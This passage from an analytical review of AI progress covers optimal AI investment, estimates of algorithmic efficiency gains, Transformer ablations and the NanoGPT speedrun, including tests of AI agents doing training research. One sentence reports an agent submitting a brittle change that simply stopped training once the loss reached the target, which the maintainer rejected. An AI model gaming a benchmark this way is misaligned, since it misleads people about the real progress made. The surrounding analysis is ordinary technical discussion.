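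The gap between this figure and what firms spent has several possible explanations. Uncertainty is the easiest to check, because GATE has an optional version in which the planner doesn't know how much work AI can do. Potlogea and Ho set a 50 per cent chance that automation would stop at 30 per cent of tasks. They also reduced the apparent return to research, to represent benefits that a private firm cannot capture. Together, the changes lowered the model's initial investment from 24 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. Actual spending was roughly 0.2 per cent, so the gap fell from about 120-fold to 75-fold.

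This test covers only a mild form of uncertainty, in which the planner has a complete list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and rules some out as AI improves. Under deep uncertainty, a cautious investor may refuse a project that the planner would fund, and the model cannot calculate how many investors would refuse.

The adjustment for private benefits also applies only to research on hardware and software. The planner still counts the full benefit of training a better model, though a private laboratory can't expect to capture all of it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that openly available models have often matched expensive proprietary ones within a year. If a laboratory believes it has a 10 per cent chance of bringing full automation forward by a year, and could keep 1 per cent of the 50 trillion dollars at stake, the attempt is worth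 50 billion dollars to it. That is much closer to what companies spend.

The default version already includes adjustment costs, so they don't explain the gap on their own, though GATE may understate them. Its formula always lets the planner build faster by paying more, whereas a factory that takes two years to build can't supply chips this year at any price. Some of the 25 trillion dollars would therefore cover the higher cost of building quickly rather than buy more chips.

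Investors may also not believe in full automation. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Someone who accepts the low figure could think even current spending is excessive. Potlogea and Ho also cite possible regulation, punitive taxes, the cost of robots for physical work, and a tendency to conform.

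The remaining possibility is that the model is wrong. In its default version the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task, and it leaves out limits on training data. It also has a single planner instead of competing firms, so it leaves out the rivalry that may explain part of the spending. Potlogea and Ho nevertheless take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weak, because a model whose growth forecast its own builders don't believe is a poor standard for judging investors. Private firms' small share of the benefits and doubt about full automation could explain most of the gap, even if investors are rational.

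GATE shows that assuming firms invest optimally is not enough to forecast how much they will invest. The optimal amount could be tens of billions of dollars or tens of trillions, depending on how much of the benefit firms expect to keep and what they believe about automation.

### What a lower loss is worth

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not the capabilities or revenue that investors in AI are paying for. Fogelson and colleagues use an approximation to connect loss with success at a task. If $\ell$ is the avoidable part of the loss per token and an answer needs $T$ correct tokens in a row, the chance of getting it right is about $e^{-\ell T}$. With an avoidable loss of 0.01, a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time on answers of 10 tokens and 37 per cent of the time on answers of 100. Halving the loss raises these to 95 and 61 per cent. The same improvement can therefore range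 from barely noticeable to transformative, depending on the use. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much compute, according to DeepMind's exponents.

Real tasks are less regular than this, because a model can recover from some mistakes and not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that performance on some tasks doesn't begin to improve until the loss falls below a threshold. Small pilot models whose losses are all above the threshold will do equally badly, so their results can't be used to predict what a larger model will be able to do. A better model also doesn't improve at everything. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Its overall score, however, beat what professional forecasters had expected the best model to achieve by June 2023,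 more than a year later.

Further training can change what a model does with the knowledge it has, as laboratories showed when they later turned to reinforcement learning. Revenue also depends on what customers will pay and how soon a rival offers something similar for less. A laboratory could therefore predict its next model's loss accurately and still have no sound basis for the probabilities or payoffs in an expected-return calculation.

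## Where algorithmic efficiency gains came from, 2012–2023

Language models improved after 2012 partly because laboratories bought more computing power and partly because they learned to use it more efficiently. According to the best-known estimate, better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss about 22,000-fold in nine years. That saving could have come from thousands of small discoveries or a handful of big ones. Its size could also depend on how much compute laboratories were buying. If so, a forecast that extends the yearly rate of algorithmic progress would fail once spending stopped growing.

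### An estimate inferred from 231 models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 of them they knew the size, the amount of training data and the date. They began with DeepMind's scaling law, in which loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and supposed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

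$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y-Y_0)}.$$

$Y$ is the year a model came out, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are yearly rates of improvement. Training compute is proportional to $ND$, so effective compute grows at the rate $g_N+g_D$ and doubles every $\ln 2/(g_N+g_D)$ years. The fitted doubling time was 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

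Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold saving by extending the trend from 2014 to 2023, an extrapolation they call naive. No comparison in the dataset shows this saving. Over those nine years, a doubling time of 8.4 months gives a saving of about 7,400-fold, and the ends of the confidence interval give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. The 22,000-fold figure uses a slightly shorter doubling time, which combines their ten best-fitting versions of the model.

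Better methods and bigger budgets also arrived together, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. In a 2025 note, Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold. The model also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted held-out results almost as well, so the data weren't enough to determine whether that assumption was true.

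Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. That year, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which compares the tokens in a passage directly through an operation called attention. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer lowers avoidable loss by 4.6 per cent. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, an older design would need about 7.2 times as much compute to match this improvement (confidence interval 3.3 to 46).

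### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured individual improvements with ablation experiments. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and recorded how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
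|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's main step instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Sets the size of each training step separately for every parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position codes | Tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the numbers within each layer | 1.17 |
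| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Simplifies the normalising step | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of training steps over the run | Below 1.05 |

None of these improvements alone halves the compute needed, and their gains overlap. When the team reverted four components of the Transformer at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the individual results gives 3.55 times. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold by multiplication. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in the original Model T because the surrounding parts don't match, so the swap exaggerates how much better the new engine is.

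The apparent size of the overlap depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted through many training runs, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9. On the individual curves, the Transformer's components overlap only modestly, but the gain over the LSTM is still far below the product.

The team then included rough estimates from other studies. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3 for better data. They brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of nearly 300 in the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained.

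### An advantage that grows with the budget

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design they fitted the curve

$$L - 1.9 = aC^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the loss, 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, $C$ is training compute and $a$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a version with components from around 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve with compute at almost the same rate, so the newer components save a similar proportion at every scale. The LSTM improves more slowly and falls further behind as budgets grow.

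Suppose a Transformer trained with compute $C$ reaches the same loss as an LSTM trained with $G$ times as much. Setting the two curves equal gives

$$G \propto C^{\alpha_T/\alpha_L-1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

for the modern Transformer, where $\alpha_T$ and $\alpha_L$ are the exponents of the Transformer and the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage is 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3, 29-fold at a loss of 4.4 and about 77-fold at the budgets typical of 2017.

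The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, which had led laboratories to train overly large models on too little text. Ho and colleagues estimated this gain at two- to fourfold for the largest models of the time. They calculated it from DeepMind's formula without training any models. Their calculation assumes that laboratories had followed the 2020 rule exactly, which is doubtful, since several trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of the rule.

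The reconstruction below uses a compute budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, representing a typical notable model of 2023. Because the gains multiply, each gain's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer sized by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
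| Changes that help equally at every scale, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents might explain the difference.

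The total of 3,360 relies on a long extrapolation. By the usual rule of $6ND$ operations, the largest Transformer run used about $2\times10^{17}$, so the reconstruction extends the curves to budgets some 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger than estimated, and the curves still pass through the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations, the total could be from 485 to nearly 36,000. An error of about 0.006 in one exponent is enough to produce that range. An earlier version of the study put the total at 6,930. The conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes supply most of the reconstructed gain is more robust, because it held across these variations.

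The comparison could overstate or understate the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Researchers have spent years tuning Transformers but have published little on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might help the LSTM catch up. For example, plain gradient descent long seemed much worse than newer methods for training Transformers, until careful tuning nearly closed the gap. On the other hand, the runs used passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that longer passages may favour Transformers.

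### The rate depends on the yardstick

If an improvement's value grows with compute, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years after the last discovery. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

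Cunningham and colleagues give a more extreme example in an appendix. Economists usually assume that capability is $C = A\,T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is now training compute, and calculate efficiency as $C/T$. Suppose the true relation is

$$C = \min(A,T)\,T,$$

so that an algorithm helps only as far as there is compute to exploit it. If laboratories already have an excellent algorithm, with $A$ far above $T$, capability equals $T^2$. Quadrupling compute then raises capability sixteenfold, and the usual calculation credits algorithms with a fourfold improvement although nobody has discovered anything. If compute stops growing, so does this apparent progress.

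Estimates of the return to research may credit researchers with gains that came from buying chips. The published rates are also hard to compare because they depend on the measure used. For 2012–2023, Ho and colleagues' doubling time implies algorithmic progress in pre-training of roughly 2.8-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies about 2.1-fold.

Later estimates are mostly higher, in part because they measure more than pre-training loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of capability score as the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumes that the score rises by $k$ for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. It estimates $k$ from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. If better recipes add $\Delta b$ to the score each year at fixed compute, the compute needed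 for a given score falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$ a year. With $k=0.168$ and $\Delta b=0.297$, that is about sixfold. However, only three families were suitable, all from Meta's LLaMA series. LLaMA 2 implied fourfold progress a year and LLaMA 3.1 implied twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty ran from no progress to fiftyfold.

Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold a year for algorithmic efficiency gains across all stages of development. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some assumptions behind estimates like these could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

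Some of what these studies measure may not be algorithmic. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in models with improvements in data. The model designs ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to the more recent OLMo-2, which includes many of the changes in the ablation table. The data ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to much larger collections such as UltraFineWeb, which uses a classifier to select pages likely to improve a model. The data improvements contributed more, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the model work of those years was much less important.

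Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, describes 2022–2024 as a period more of scaling up than of new algorithms, and sees signs that architectures and optimizers have contributed more since then. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't test these claims, because every run used the same dataset. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate can't either, because it combines gains from cleaner data with gains from using the same data better.

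### Testing the two models on the record

The switch to the Transformer architecture supplied 72 per cent of the reconstructed gain, and most other changes contributed little, which is the skewed pattern an evolutionary model predicts. The overlap between components also fits a model of search in which each part has to work with the parts around it. But skewed gains are compatible with rational investment too, so choosing between the two models depends partly on whether laboratories could tell in advance that the Transformer would succeed.

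Researchers in 2017 had good reason to adopt the Transformer, but they couldn't have known how much its advantage would grow. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in which Google researchers introduced the design, reported that it translated better than earlier networks after much less training. The largest model in the paper took about $2\times10^{19}$ operations, and GPT-3 later used more than ten thousand times as many, so the 2017 results couldn't show how the advantage would change over that range. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and became several times larger by 2023.

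The order of discovery is weaker evidence that firms did the most valuable projects first. The largest gain came early and smaller refinements followed, which is consistent with that explanation. But nobody could have refined the Transformer before it existed, so the order would have been the same even if firms had not ranked projects by value.

The dependence of efficiency gains on scale fits well with a rational-choice model, in which the pace of progress follows spending. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a single discovery whose advantage rises with compute would produce a smooth yearly trend in efficiency. This would also explain a result that puzzled Ho and colleagues. They reasoned that if the Transformer had been a one-off breakthrough, measured progress should have slowed after 2018. It sped up slightly instead, although their data were too sparse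 for a firm conclusion.

This pattern shows that gains needed investment, but not that anyone had calculated the return on it. Laboratories that kept enlarging their training runs out of habit would have seen the same trend. Both the rational-choice and evolutionary models therefore imply that forecasts should tie efficiency gains to planned compute rather than to elapsed time. Extending the yearly rate will predict too much progress if chip supplies or budgets stop growing. By the same reasoning, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress would be ineffective unless they also limited compute.

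### Why the gains depend on scale

Perhaps the methods that work well are the ones that exploit large amounts of compute, and there is little room to improve small models. If so, a long chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress even if laboratories searched hard for alternatives.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that laboratories found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. They imagine a world in which researchers know which architecture would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use it. They suggest that we don't live in that world partly because researchers short of compute have no incentive to look for such an architecture and couldn't test it if they found it. If incentives did shape the search, as in directed technical change, a lasting compute shortage would redirect it toward methods that need less compute, and rapid progress on fixed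 hardware might still be possible. Selection could also have produced the bias toward large-scale methods, without researchers foreseeing which methods would scale.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. These would show how strongly existing methods depend on compute but not why, because each explanation was built to account for that dependence. An experiment to decide between the explanations would have to control the compute available during the search.

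A laboratory could give two groups of teams the same staff time and the same number of training runs, but limit one group to runs of $10^{18}$ operations and let the other use up to $10^{21}$. Evaluators would test every method, including discarded ones, at a range of scales. If there are few improvements to find in small models, the teams with small runs would soon stop making progress even at their own scale. If incentives or selection produced the bias, those teams would find methods that beat the standard recipe at $10^{18}$ operations but lose that advantage in larger runs.

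The teams would also have to write down and rank their ideas before testing them. If firms aim their research at the scale they expect to use, the two groups would propose different ideas. If they instead find what suits that scale by testing and selection, the groups would propose similar ideas but keep different ones.

The experiment is affordable, since a modern AI chip can do $10^{18}$ operations in about an hour and $10^{21}$ in about a month. But it would have to run for a long time, because every team would start with textbooks and software from a decade of scaling up, and teams with small runs might need years to stop relying on them.

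### The Transformer and the hardware lottery

An LSTM processes tokens one at a time. A graphics processor is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once, so an LSTM leaves much of it idle. During training, a Transformer can process every token in a passage at the same time. Google's researchers designed it partly for this reason and trained their best model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

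Engineers had developed graphics processors for video games. In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Suitable machines for neural networks took decades to arrive. In 2012 a team at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later another group trained one of similar size on three computers with graphics processors. A winning idea can become locked in once chips and software adapt to it.

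Gundlach and colleagues count operations rather than hours or dollars, so the gain they measured for the Transformer doesn't come directly from keeping the chips busy. On their curves, it would beat their LSTM even on a machine that ran both at full speed. Hardware may still have contributed indirectly, because the design that suited the chips also attracted years of tuning.

Attempts to replace the Transformer since 2023 give some idea of how strong the lock-in is. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so long documents need a great deal of it. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023) returns to the older method of keeping a running summary, so its computation grows only in proportion to length. Gu and Dao wrote special software to make Mamba run fast on graphics processors, so this alternative also had to fit the established hardware.

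In 2024 researchers led by Nvidia trained Mamba-based models and a Transformer, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same data. The pure Mamba models did worse than the Transformer at tasks such as copying text from their input. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests. In 2025 the developers of xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, reported that it reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute, though this result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, part of the 352-fold gain reflects how little work had gone into improving the LSTM.

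These cases are hard to reconcile with complete lock-in to the Transformer. Firms paid for large tests of rival designs, as economists who doubt lock-in would expect, and some adopted what worked. They mostly adopted hybrids close to the Transformer, which fits an evolutionary model slightly better than a rational-choice one. But a rational firm with a large stock of Transformer software would also start with hybrids, because they are cheaper to try.

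The Chinese company MiniMax moved the other way, releasing a large hybrid model in January 2025 and returning to full attention that October. Its engineers explained that the hybrid had matched full attention in ordinary tests but had shown weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale, and that the software for alternatives to full attention was less mature. Small tests had made the hybrid look better than it was, but the opposite error is harder to detect. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones in small runs and better in large ones. A laboratory that screens ideas only in small runs would discard such an algorithm and have no evidence of the mistake.

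## The NanoGPT speedrun: a public contest in training efficiency

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It reveals some of what laboratories seldom let outsiders see: which variants were tried, which were kept and who copied them. Every record since 2024 has come with its code, so anyone can see what the new record changed, whose program it started from and how much time it saved.

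### How the contest works

Entrants race to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the target comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who took 45 minutes to match the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Entrants may change almost anything except the stream of training data. Because the same program gives a slightly different loss each time it runs, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 per cent significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The next entrant usually starts from the winning code.

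The record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and hardly moved until July. It then fell by 20 per cent in three months, although some observers had taken the plateau as a sign that no improvements were left. By March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes.

The contest's best-known product is Muon, an optimizer. An optimizer is the part of a training program that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. Muon adjusts each change to a matrix of parameters so that the change is about equally strong in every direction. In October 2024 it cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. In a draft theory paper, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested a fast way to compute the adjustment, and Jordan's group settled the details by experiment. The group chose coefficients with which the calculation never reaches the exact answer, because a rough answer turned out to be good enough.

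### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026 METR published a classification of the first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set. An analyst reviewed the code changes with an AI coding tool and judged how deep each idea was and where it came from.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Share of the log gain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7-fold | 55% | Flash Attention 3, a faster program for attention |
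| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold | 32% | Skip connections from a network for image processing |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6-fold | 14% | Muon |

Of the 31-fold total speed-up, shallow and moderate ideas together contributed a factor of 21, and deeper ones the remaining factor of about 1.5. One record cut the time by 30 per cent, mostly by switching to a newly released software library. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later ones were inventions. These labels involve judgement. Even Muon, the clearest invention, was partly imported, since Jordan traces many of its details to experiments in an earlier image-recognition contest.

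Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human. In one, the *Aster* (2026) system took eight iterations to cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by reorganising how the program reads memory. Another agent, Station, found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, an error that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but they looked much like the ideas behind recent human records. Nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed before these records, how much computing the agents used or how closely people directed them.

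### The sizes of the gains

The contest seems to have had two phases. A planner who started with the improvements that gave the most gain for the effort would instead have needed steadily more effort for each further gain. The table combines Jordan's record times with METR's later analysis of 82 records.

| | Records 2 to 19 (to January 2025) | Records 20 to 82 (to April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total cut in training time | 93% | 57% |
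| Average cut per record | 14% | 1.3% |
| Largest single cut | 32% | Under 8% |
| Estimated human labour per 1% | About 200 dollars | About 2,500 dollars |

The gains in the first phase were very unequal, with five records supplying nearly half of the whole 31-fold improvement, measured in logarithms. Gains went from large and easy to small and hard, as they would if contributors had worked down a planner's list. Contributors did have some foresight, since most of their early ideas had already worked elsewhere, but the order also depended on what was available, as it did with the Transformer. The first phase also resembles the copying stage of an evolutionary model, in which progress slows as laggards catch up.

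The second phase can be compared with random search. Suppose the quality of trials has a Pareto tail with exponent $\alpha$, and the current record is $x$. The chance that a trial beats the record by a factor of at least $c$, given that it beats it at all, is

$$\frac{(cx)^{-\alpha}}{x^{-\alpha}} = c^{-\alpha}.$$

The current record $x$ cancels out, so proportional gains don't shrink as the record improves. With an average gain of 1.3 per cent, the largest of 63 gains would typically be about 6 per cent, which fits the observed limit of 8 per cent.

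However, the timing of the records doesn't fit independent draws. By the rule for counting records, such draws would take more than $10^{33}$ trials to set 77 records. The speedrun is better described as a search that starts from the latest record each time, with a similar spread of small improvements available.

Contributors describe working largely by trial and error. One whom METR interviewed spent about three days trying some 30 ideas. Most failed, and the one that worked cut the training time by 3.1 per cent. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a leading contributor advises having many ideas rather than good ones. This contributor had stopped trying to predict results and asked only whether an idea was plausible and how to test it. One improvement came from using 56 or 72 of a certain kind of parameter instead of 64, for reasons the contributor didn't fully understand.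 But the contributor also found ideas by studying what the model had learned, so the trials weren't blind.

This evidence favours an evolutionary account of the second phase, though it comes from very few people, and contributors didn't publish rankings of their ideas in advance.

### What a 1 per cent gain costs

In July 2026 METR used the contest to compare the cost of human and AI research. It defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and human researchers make equal progress. At smaller budgets the agent gives more improvement per dollar than people do, and at larger budgets it gives less.

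METR estimated the human labour by interviewing two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours and saved 9.8 per cent in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR then used an AI model to estimate the labour behind every record from its code and discussion. The estimates for the six records were too low, so METR multiplied every estimate by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1 per cent since record 19. At 150 dollars an hour, that is 2,400 dollars, which METR rounded to 2,500.

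The true cost could be much higher. One interviewee had also spent around 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about the contest. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two interviewees reported for the six records. METR's figure also excludes the work behind published papers, the cost of computing and the time of people who never set a record.

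The labour needed for each 1 per cent gain in training speed stayed about the same while speed doubled. In the Jones law, this implies a $\beta$ near zero, so improvements weren't getting harder to find. One interviewee reported that his tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas became scarcer, so the two effects may have cancelled. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The evidence is also weak, because the AI model's estimates of labour matched the contributors' own reports poorly.

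To test AI agents, METR started six models from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 chips, up to five days and up to 10,000 dollars for computing and model use. Several of the apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Opus 4.8 did best, cutting the time by about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5, which cut it by about 1 per cent. Their expenditure horizons were 3,300 and 2,300 dollars, compared with about 250,000 dollars for all the human labour in the contest's history.

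The agents' returns diminished quickly. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget produced roughly the same gain, as it would if the attempts were independent draws from an exponential tail. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, most of them small changes to a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas were fit to merge, but these accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the time saved. He rejected some of the others as brittle, including one that stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. His favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data.

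METR ran each model only once, so it can't separate a model's ability from luck. The horizons also depend heavily on the human benchmark. If a 1 per cent gain costs people only 1,000 dollars, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to 120 dollars, and if it costs them 10,000, the horizon rises to 14,400. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's set-up encouraged the agents to keep all the chips busy. The runs also measured only agents working alone, and a researcher using an agent might do better than either would alone.

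### Longer runs with newer models

Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models and tools for automated research, has run its own tests on another version of the contest, in which entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings and compete to use the fewest training steps. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first test, which used two agents and about 10,000 runs. The agents reached 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, but the best result relied heavily on methods copied from human entries, and people intervened around 100 times. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

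In August 2026 the company published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
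| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

These are best results, so they overstate how well the models typically do. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising after a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point, so many neighbouring places in the ranking could be due to luck. Kimi K3 did 44 steps better with the company's own software, Prime Agent, than with the program from the model's developer, but *Prime Agent* (2026) reports that the choice of software had little effect compared with the noise.

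Fable 5 and Opus 5 led even when Prime Intellect compared models on equal time, experiments or output. Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better. They repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made results worse separately but improved them together. Testing pairs can reach designs that no single improving step would lead to, so it offers a way past the local peak where Alchian's nearsighted grasshopper can get stuck.

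None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful techniques all resembled published ones, which may have been in the models' training data. Closing 82 per cent of the gap therefore does not mean that the models did 82 per cent of the research that people had done. On *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, agents recovered only 9.3 per cent of human progress and used most of their computing power to tune settings.

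Other developers report better results and a similar limit. In June 2026 the company Recursive claimed, in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, that its automated system had set a record for small-model training speed. *Athanor* (2026), which describes agents that run the later stages of training a model, found that the clearest limit on these agents was the diversity of their ideas.

### The apple-picking model

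Why would an agent that finds 1 per cent cheaply not find another 1 per cent when someone runs it again? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. Let $s$ be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. If $x_H$ and $x_A$ are spending on humans and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which a dollar of each finds improvements, the share left to find is

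$$s\,e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-s)\,e^{-r_Hx_H}.$$

The first term is the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can reach. A laboratory can't shrink the second term by spending more on agents.

Suppose agents can find 30 per cent of the improvements, and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The cheapest plan is to use agents until they have found 74 per cent of the improvements they can find, or 22 per cent of the total, and then switch to people. Spending the same amount on agents again would yield only another 6 per cent of the total. From early evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent working on a well-studied problem is worth between a week and a month of professional work, and running two agents would not double that value.

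A new model with a longer reach would bring another burst of improvements and another stall. In the usual research-investment model, AI multiplies the research effort, so progress speeds up. It stays faster if $\beta$ is near zero, and the contest's recent record suggests that it is. In the apple-picking model, agents raise the level of technology once, and human researchers then continue at their old proportional rate.

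The model draws on both traditions. The laboratory divides its budget rationally, but neither people nor agents know which apple they will find next. The model differs from the Jones law mainly in that a single number no longer describes the state of technology. Two programs can be equally fast, yet one may still have many easy improvements left because no agent has worked on it.

This helps explain why agents did so much better in Prime Intellect's test than in METR's. Fable 5 cut training steps by 17 per cent from a baseline that omitted many known methods. In METR's test, Opus 4.8 saved 1.5 per cent on a program that people and earlier agents had already improved 77 times. But the models, rules and measures also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

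The predicted stall is harder to find. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 leveled off, but the newer models' gains were still rising with the logarithm of spending. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day and 284 more over the following week, so its progress slowed sharply but didn't stop. Equal-time comparisons offer some support for jumps between generations. After 24 hours, Opus 5 was 135 steps ahead of Opus 4.8, about two and a half times the usual difference between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol led GPT-5.5 by 74 steps, a little more than that difference.

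Even if the model is right, overall AI progress may look smooth, because laboratories release models and update their tools often, people use AI in their own research, and a human discovery can open up new improvements for agents to find. The model also allows for self-sustaining acceleration, which would begin if easy improvements were so plentiful that those found by each generation of agents expanded what the next could find by a larger amount than before. A clearer test would be to give one fixed agent increasingly large budgets on one problem, then repeat the experiment with its successor.

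### From a small model to the frontier

The 31-fold speed-up overstates how fast AI research moves, because the starting program was well behind published practice. From January 2025 to April 2026, when the contest depended more on new ideas, training speed roughly doubled each year. That is close to the 2.1-fold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for pre-training, although the contest figure also includes gains from using the chips more efficiently.

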